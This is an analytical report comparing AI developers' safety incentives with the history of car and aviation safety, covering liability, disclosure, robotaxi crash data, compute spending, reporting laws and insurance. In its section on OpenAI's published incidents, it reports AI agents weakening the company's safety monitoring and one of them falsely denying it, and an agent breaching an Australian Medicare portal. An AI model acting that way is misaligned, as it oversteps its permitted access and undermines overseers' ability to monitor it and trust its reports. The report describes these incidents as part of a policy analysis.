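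When New York City's chatbot gave business owners illegal advice, anyone could read the answers and see where they came from. Severe harms can be much harder to trace. If criminals lock a hospital's files, investigators may never learn whether the attackers used AI to write their code, let alone which company's model they used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that companies have weak incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace.

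The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* attributes part of the difference between transport and social media to how easily harm can be traced to a product. A crash damages a company's reputation at once, while researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds cause. AI will probably resemble transport in some uses and social media in others.

Software failures should be easier to investigate than crashes, because an agent can log every action with little effort. But the developer or its customer usually holds the log, and AI has no equivalent of the NTSB with a legal right to examine it. Higgins proposes that every AI product have a button that sends a report to both its maker and a shared safety organisation. Aviation's experience suggests that companies would need legal protection before they shared anything embarrassing, and that customers would be unlikely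 to demand such a system.

### Who bears the loss

Even when everyone knows who caused a failure, the developer may lose little by it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells one model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the price, the firms add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. In simplified form, a firm's cost for each unit it sells is

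cost = a + b ÷ n^β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, *n* is the amount of safety training data and *β* measures how fast training helps. If *β* is one half, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

The travel agencies bear that cost, for example when a chatbot misstates a booking's cancellation terms. Each has a strong reason to make its chatbot safer, because lower costs let it take business from the others. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes them spend more on safety than would be best for their combined profits. The developer may spend too little, because bargaining gives it only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. If it kept half the benefit, for example, it would stop investing once another dollar of training brought the agencies less than two dollars. In the model, a legal minimum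 for safety raises investment, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy's result covers only lower-impact errors and depends on a paying customer who suffers when the model fails. The victim of a fake sexual image has no contract with anyone in the supply chain, and neither would most victims of an escaped model or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. This makes AI a harder case for market demand than aviation, where a crash usually kills the airline's own customers and crew. Cars are closer to AI, since they also kill pedestrians, whom car buyers had little reason to pay to protect.

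The largest AI developers could pay for a fairly bad accident. In 2025, Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company, and concluded that Google and Microsoft could survive it but many startups could not. Anthropic and OpenAI were borderline because they might have been able to raise the money from investors.

The damages from a worse disaster could still be more than any developer could pay. If an AI-assisted attack killed 100,000 people and each life were valued at $10 million, damages for the deaths alone would come to $1 trillion. The developer's share price would probably collapse long before the company could sell enough shares to pay that. So courts can make a developer pay in full for small failures, such as a bad answer that calls for a refund, but not for the largest ones.

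Trout came to think limited assets were not the main problem. Some founders believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will shape humanity's future, and Trout doubts that making them hold another $20 billion in cash would change what they do. A developer that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival. McDonnell Douglas faced similar competitive pressure in 1972.

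### Quick repairs and shared faults

AI developers can clearly fix faults after sale faster than car and aircraft makers can. Ford had to persuade owners to bring 1.5 million cars to a garage, while a developer that runs its model on its own computers can replace it for every user in a day. If an update makes a chatbot flatter its users or refuse harmless requests, complaints arrive quickly and the developer can go back to the old version. But an update cannot restore a database that a model has deleted, or recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

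Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that in June 2026 Waymo recalled the software on all its driverless cars and suspended highway driving. Waymo can send new software to every car at once, but its engineers may not yet know how to fix the problem.

Widespread use should also expose rare failures sooner. General Motors' airbag cars had too few crashes in the 1970s for anyone to judge the airbags. If people gave one AI model 100 million tasks a day, a failure that happened once in 10 million tasks would occur ten times a day, and the developer could find it if users reported it. Frequent model releases reduce this advantage, because each new model starts without a record. Heavy use also can't reveal a failure that depends on circumstances that haven't yet arisen, such as a model gaining access to a system it could damage.

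Wide use also means that one fault can affect every user at once. A bad update could make customer-service chatbots worse at thousands of companies on the same morning, which would be a brief annoyance. Trout gives a severe example, in which an AI coding agent introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. *AI as Normal Technology* suggests another, in which an agent that controls almost every consumer device destroys data on a catastrophic scale.

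Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous AI failure in a given year. If their failures are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one company will have a disaster, and the others can learn from it. If they all use one model and the fault affects them all at once, the average loss is the same, but nothing happens in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining year all 1,000 companies fail together. Customers get no warning, and an insurer cannot use premiums from unaffected companies to pay the others. The 737 MAX also had a shared fault, but its two crashes came more than four months apart, which gave Boeing and the FAA a chance to act after the first.

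### Can incentives make safety sell?

Arbel accepts that markets do not fully reward properties such as resistance to deception, and proposes paying for them through tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing and perhaps a 10 percent credit for customers who choose certified AI services. The best argument for this is that leading developers have plenty of money, so a modest credit could influence which project gets the next team of engineers. It would also help develop the tests that any later law would need.

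Volvo's three-point belt is weak evidence that the market rewards safety, because nobody has shown that giving away the design brought Volvo customers. Arbel's comparison with drugs for rare diseases is better. A 1983 American law offered tax credits for developing them, and hundreds reached the market. But those drugs had identifiable patients who wanted them, and regulators had to approve each one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the drug industry's relative caution to strict approval, liability and insurance, and finds that AI mostly lacks these checks. Arbel's example of energy-efficient appliances has a similar limit, because their owners save on electricity bills, while customers see no saving from preventing an AI disaster.

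Car history offers a closer precedent for Arbel's idea. The 1984 version of Standard 208 gave manufacturers extra credit for airbags, and Chrysler and others soon fitted them. That incentive worked within a legal requirement. Arbel also argues that companies can't easily game prestige, such as a high place on a public safety leaderboard. But some car makers reinforced only the side of the car that insurers were testing, which suggests that companies can. The evidence supports adding incentives to rules, provided that independent testers keep changing the tests.

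### Is aviation a race to the top?

*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Gupta's (2020) summary of Will Hunt's 2020 study of AI in aviation, reports that Hunt found little evidence that competition would override safety. Hunt interviewed people in the industry and described a gentle race to the top. Companies were using AI for maintenance forecasts, route planning and advice to staff rather than letting it fly aircraft. The 737 MAX crashes had shown how serious the consequences of a failure could be. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

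Progress since then has been as slow as Hunt expected, at least in Europe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and was still working through the comments in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The proposal encourages controlled experiments in lower-risk areas (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). One finalist in a competition at EASA's September conference helps pilots compare options, and its maker stresses that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". But EASA's June draft guidance also covers operations where the human may be remote or absent.

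Hunt's evidence supports regulation more than customer demand as the explanation for aviation's caution about AI. Companies were holding back from using AI partly because they had no approved way to show that it was safe, and certification takes years. In the Airbus episode, airlines discouraged a manufacturer from competing on safety. The software that brought down the two MAX aircraft went through the same certification system, after Boeing's staff had avoided describing it as new. Aviation is cautious about AI when regulators recognise it as new and can refuse to approve it.

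### Boeing as a warning

Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) uses the same crashes to argue that AI companies should not regulate themselves. The argument doesn't depend on executives being bad people. They may take one shortcut to meet a launch date, and that can become a habit. Southwest's contract and the decision to leave MCAS out of the manual fit this account well.

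Center for AI Policy gets some details of the Boeing 737 MAX case wrong. It calls the fault an autopilot flaw, but MCAS acted while pilots were flying by hand. It also reports that Boeing had pleaded guilty to fraud, when Boeing had only agreed to do so. A judge later rejected the agreement, and the court eventually dismissed the case. The larger difficulty is that Boeing was already regulated, and the FAA certified the MAX without understanding MCAS. The case therefore supports having a regulator with its own experts and access to information about safety problems, which a law alone would not provide.

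### Did people simply not want belts?

Low demand for car safety in 1956 was a poor guide to what people would accept after laws and publicity. Few people ordered Ford's seat belts that year, and most people ignored the belts in their cars until the 1980s. This is good evidence for some commentators' view that competition cut corners on safety because customers wanted it to. But *It's Time to Market*, a newsletter article about driverless cars, reports that American belt use rose from 11 percent in 1982 to 47 percent in 1988, and gives much of the credit to advertisements with talking crash-test dummies. State belt laws arrived in the same years and probably did more.

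Low spending on protection against AI disasters may be just as poor a guide today. The argument is also weaker for AI because someone who refused a seat belt mainly risked their own life, while a company that buys a cheaper, less careful AI system may be risking other people's.

*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* errs in the opposite direction when it claims that every study refuted the idea that consumers would choose safety. Nearly half of Ford's 1956 customers bought crash padding, and Rohlfs and colleagues estimated that more than half of used-car buyers would pay for a driver airbag. The paper's narrower claim that customers cannot reward protection from hazards they cannot observe holds up better.

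### What delay costs

R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* blames excessive caution for an "invisible graveyard" of people whom safer technology would have saved. Two bills to create national rules for driverless cars failed in Congress after 2017, and more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. The paper concedes that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths. It is right that delaying safer technology can kill people, as years of delay with airbags did.

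However, the number is a poor measure of the harm from the bills' failure. If driverless cars had done 1 percent of American driving throughout those seven years and had cut deaths by 82 percent, the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports, they would have saved about 2,300 people. That would have taken some 30 billion driverless miles a year, but Waymo's cars had covered only about 270 million in total by June 2026. The technology also was not ready everywhere. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, a state that had welcomed such testing.

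*AI as Normal Technology* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same industry, that the careful company won. Waymo leads, while Cruise and Uber's driverless unit took more risks and failed. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so a regulator turned its safety problem into a commercial one, as the FAA did when it grounded the DC-10. Four companies are also too few to establish a pattern, and it is still unclear how one of them, Tesla, will fare.

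### Where the analogy stops

A car has a fairly clear purpose, so engineers can design a crash test for it. The same AI model may help with homework, write contracts and operate a company's computers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety can only be judged in the context of use, because protection may come from the system around a model. EASA asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within a "declared operational domain". A developer could supply such evidence for a tool that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has no such domain. The kind of standards that worked for cars will therefore be easier to apply to particular uses of AI than to the models themselves.

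Pinto buyers did not want a dangerous fuel tank, but some AI customers may also want the hazardous behavior itself. A criminal would prefer a model that helps with fraud or weapons, and some ordinary users choose models with fewer restrictions because refusals annoy them. For this kind of harm, market demand can reward the less careful developer even when every customer knows what the product does.

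Cars and aircraft became safer partly because investigators could study one crash before the next happened. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will improve in a similar way, because organisations will want a system to work reliably in minor tasks before they use it for important ones. This should catch faults that show up in minor tasks, but it offers much less protection against faults that appear only once a system has more power, or whose first serious accident is too large to recover from.

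## Observation: what AI developers fund and disclose without being made to

AI developers have had only a few years to show what they will do about safety before the law compels them, whereas car makers and airlines had decades. Most of the useful evidence about AI developers dates from 2025 and 2026. Deciding which of their actions were voluntary takes some care, because a company may act a week before a regulator would have ordered it to, or present as a courtesy something that federal rules already require. Driverless taxis are a good place to start because their operators are more like airlines than other AI businesses are. They sell an AI system partly on its safety record to passengers who would be in any crash.

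### Cruise's incomplete crash report

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to NHTSA, and its written report left out the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise staff then tried to show the agency a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. They handed over a copy of the video that day, but the company did not correct the report or mention the dragging in a later one. In November 2024 Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

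California had revoked Cruise's permit after the crash, and the company stopped operating for a time. A state regulator also fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. GM (2024) announced in December that it would stop funding the taxi business. It cited a more competitive market and the time and money needed to expand, and did not mention safety.

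GM's explanation is credible but incomplete. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports that Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million. But because of the crash, Cruise also lost its permit and much of the time it needed to become profitable. Nobody can tell whether riders would have abandoned Cruise, because the state took away its permit before they had much chance to choose.

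### What Waymo publishes

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and now leads the American market, publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent lower than the estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. The rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95 percent lower.

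Outside researchers have confirmed much of this. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars travelled about 50 million miles. Researchers excluded scrapes that a human driver would not have reported to the police, which left 64 crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The difference varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

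Waymo's mileage is still too short to judge its rate of fatal crashes. At the national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. A system half or twice as safe as human drivers could have the same number by chance. The software also keeps changing, as the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, so many of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

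Waymo describes its data as voluntarily shared, which is true of only part of it:

| What Waymo did | Did the law or a regulator require it? |
|---|---|
| Report its crashes to NHTSA | Yes, since 2021 |
| Publish how many miles its cars drive without a person | No |
| Publish a comparison with human drivers | No |
| Recall faulty software | Yes, once it knew of a safety defect |
| Stop freeway rides in California in November 2026 | Yes |
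| Stop freeway rides in other states that month | No |

Self-driving car companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and according to IIHS only Waymo volunteers it. Without mileage, the public cannot work out the other companies' crash rates. If passengers took missing mileage as a bad sign, the safest of these companies would gain by publishing its figures, then the next safest, until only the worst withheld them. That has not happened, so withholding mileage probably does these companies little harm.

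Waymo is doing roughly what Ford did in 1956, when its dealers showed customers photographs of crashed Fords beside crashed Chevrolets, but Waymo compares itself with human drivers rather than a rival taxi company.

### The faults on freeways

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways from the human figures, and the company's most public failures occurred on freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In the spring of 2026, several cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo stopped its freeway service nationwide and in June recalled the software on more than 3,800 cars (Dent 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). It began returning to freeways in late July.

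The repair did not work. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else. It issued another recall, covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy.

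Waymo had similar trouble with school buses. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a software update had failed to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after the update. Even when a developer can send out a repair quickly, somebody still has to check that it worked, and in this case regulators counted the failures that followed.

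Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the freeway incidents. California therefore acted on near misses, which the FAA failed to do before the 2025 collision over the Potomac. Waymo also had a strong commercial reason to fix the fault, since it lost its freeway service twice in one year. It probably failed because the problem was hard, more than because it neglected the problem. But the episode fits the older pattern in which a company handles common hazards very well and rare conditions much less well.

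### Whether riders pay for safety

Riders pay more for a Waymo. In a 2025 comparison of San Francisco fares by the ride-price app Obi, the average Waymo trip cost about $20, against about $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week.

This is the best purchase evidence for any AI product that advertises its safety, but it doesn't separate safety from other reasons to pay. Riders may be paying for a clean car, novelty or a ride without a driver. Separating these motives would take something like the used-car study of airbags, which compared nearly identical cars that differed in one feature. Robotaxi companies offer no such pair, and only one of them publishes enough for riders to compare safety records.

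### What general-purpose developers spend

The companies that sell general-purpose models disclose even less. No leading developer regularly publishes how much money it spends on safety or how many people work on it. The closest substitute for these figures is the share of computing power that goes to safety, because computing is a developer's largest cost and its research teams compete for it.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily published the share of its research computing that went to safety work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share was about 6 percent in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI carried out itself took about 12 percent. Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted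 as safety. The total excludes the computing that serves customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing must be smaller unless serving customers includes a good deal of safety work.

In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. Arbel writes that the team got only 1 to 2 percent. The team broke up in 2024 after its leaders left.

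The size of the shortfall depends on which total the percentages refer to. The pledge covered computing that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if its supply later grew tenfold, 2 percent of the larger supply would have met the pledge in full. Arbel doesn't settle this, and OpenAI never published an accounting that would. The nearest precedent is General Motors, which promised airbags on a million of its 1974 cars and sold about 10,000 in three years. In both cases, outsiders had no contract or rule they could use to enforce the promise.

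OpenAI has since spent heavily on a different kind of safety work. In August 2026 it paused some training of its most advanced models and said new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's 2026 computing commitments at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. If the overhead applied to only a tenth of that $50 billion, it would cost about $1 billion.

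That is a large sum for a company to spend without a legal order. It followed a cluster of incidents in which OpenAI's agents misbehaved, some of them inside its own systems, so the company was partly protecting itself. An airline that buys better maintenance after nearly losing an aircraft has the same motive. This motive helps, but it is weaker when the victims would be strangers.

Counts of published research offer a rough cross-check. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, then used a language model to judge from their titles which were about safety. The safety share had risen at OpenAI and fallen steadily at Anthropic. Titles are a poor measure of effort, a limitation noted in the analysis, and Anthropic may have begun to write more about its products. Still, the result suggests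 that a company's reputation is a poor guide to its current priorities, which matters if customers are supposed to reward careful developers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had promised to halt development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy, replacing the commitment to pause on its own with non-binding plans. In November more than 1,000 people signed a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that cited the change and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

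Anthropic holds that a pause only works if its rivals join in. In October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Securities law requires a company to tell investors about the main risks to its business, so this disclosure is not voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz also thinks the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". A prospectus has to reassure investors, so it may understate what the company would do in practice.

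Companies in both industries have reasoned this way. Early airlines asked for federal rules that would bind their competitors too, and General Motors complained that it alone would bear the expense of airbags if the deadline moved. Like the early airlines, Anthropic's chief executive calls for every developer to slow down together, but the company resembles General Motors in giving up its own commitment before any such arrangement existed. If Anthropic is right about its rivals, customers would not have rewarded it enough to cover the cost of pausing.

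Others in the industry seem to share that view. Insiders told Axios that the race between companies may be impossible to reconcile with safety (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*).

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models what might happen if a regulator decided how much computing went to safety. The extra computing could come from research into better models or from customers, who would get less or worse service. In the main version, taking it from customers early cuts the chance of a catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 51 percent, or from an assumed 25 percent to 14 percent. Because the starting points are assumptions, the results are more informative about the trade-off than about the real risk. Customers give up service for safety in this model only because the regulator requires it.

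### Restrictions that cost the seller something

Some developers have accepted a commercial cost to limit harm to people who are not their customers, which simple theories of market demand do not predict. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was unusually good at hacking. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to look for flaws in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was better at finding them.

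The restriction lasted about two months. On June 9 Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay cost Anthropic sales, though publicity about the model's power may have offset some of the loss. Anthropic would also have suffered if criminals had used its product in a widely reported attack. Even so, no rule forced the delay, and a company that cared only about the next quarter's sales would probably have released the model in April.

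Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

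Despite the omission, the model ranked first on December 3 among models that anyone can download, on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its customers do not seem to have punished the omission, which resembles Ford's experience in 1956, when safety neither won nor lost the company many sales. A further problem is that someone with the right data could train the missing skill back into a downloadable model.

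### Incidents that OpenAI chose to publish

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On October 20 it described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Few car makers of the 1950s would have volunteered anything comparable, and other developers can learn from these disclosures.

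But the company decided which cases to publish, when, and how to describe them. In June one of its agents breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

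Airline reporting was at a similar stage in 1974, when United's warning about the approach to Dulles did not reach TWA's pilots. OpenAI's list is not backed by a programme like NASA's, which collects reports from every airline. Anthropic's plan comes closer. It would let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, check its safety practices and report incidents. However, they would be there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas NTSB investigators can investigate without a company's invitation.

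### How reliable the products are

Capability has improved much faster than reliability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

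Few customers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so METR also estimates the task length at which a model succeeds in 80 percent of attempts. In late 2025, METR's estimate for a 50 percent success rate was 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80 percent, it was 27 minutes for the Claude model and 32 for OpenAI's. The margins of error were wide, so the reversal may be chance, but the large gain at 50 percent clearly brought no matching gain at 80 percent.

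Even 80 percent is a low standard, because an agent that succeeds at each of ten consecutive steps 80 percent of the time finishes all ten only 11 percent of the time. Neither measure reflects how bad the failures are, so a task abandoned halfway and a deleted database count equally in METR's figures.

Other tests, including those by Rabanser and colleagues, support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

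This is one organisation's work, graded by its own staff, so another employer might rank the models differently. The gap is still a problem for the view that customers will reward reliability, because a buyer who compared the two models by their benchmark scores would have had no reason to pay more for the one that did better work. Careful business customers can run their own trials, as Epoch did, and some presumably pay more for models that do well in them. No public study has separated what customers pay for reliability from what they pay for capability, or measured what they would pay to prevent a rare disaster.

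### Reporting laws now in force

A California law in force since January 2026 makes some disclosure mandatory. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

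The law defines such an incident narrowly. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over one when this kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody and would probably not have qualified. The agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then denied it comes closer to qualifying. The law also lets the developer decide what its plan promises, so a company can comply with a weak plan.

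The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which for a large developer would far exceed California's maximum.

The American federal government is only beginning to set up AI incident reporting. A task force that President Trump set up in October 2026 has asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to establish ways of reporting AI incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Reporting incidents would not ensure that anyone investigates them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for years that the United States needs a national algorithms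 safety board, modelled partly on the NTSB, but no such board exists for general-purpose AI. The NTSB does investigate driverless cars, and is investigating an incident in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

### Lawsuits and insurance

AI companies are starting to face liability in court for some harms. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed after a 14-year-old user killed himself, and the company later agreed to settle. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin note that the states relied on consumer protection law, following New Mexico's case against Meta. In Europe, a new directive that applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if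 a company withholds evidence it has been ordered to produce.

Voluntary standards may also matter in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that American judges ask what a reasonable company would have done, which can be more than companies usually do. Its example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a jury could hold a developer to a published safety framework that no law required it to follow.

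Such a rule would help victims whose injuries a court can trace to one product. It might also discourage developers from writing ambitious standards that a plaintiff could later quote. Kierans and colleagues expect the opposite, because good records of safety decisions reduce a careful company's legal risk. Both effects are plausible, and there are too few cases to tell which is stronger.

Insurers have been cautious. Since January 2026, standard American policy wording has allowed them to exclude generative AI claims from ordinary business liability cover. The *Financial Times* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had up to about $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the amount. That is about 1.5 percent of the $20 billion that Trout took as roughly the most insurers would cover for one company. Specialist cover does exist. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has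 insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Trout's own employer tests AI agents before insuring the businesses that use them.

These policies suit frequent and measurable failures, such as a chatbot wrongly promising refunds, because an insurer can estimate the losses from experience. They help little with a disaster that has never happened. The nuclear industry faced that problem in the 1950s. Kierans and colleagues describe how Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available, so victims could expect quick payment up to the cap. The cap did not reduce the harm a larger accident could cause.
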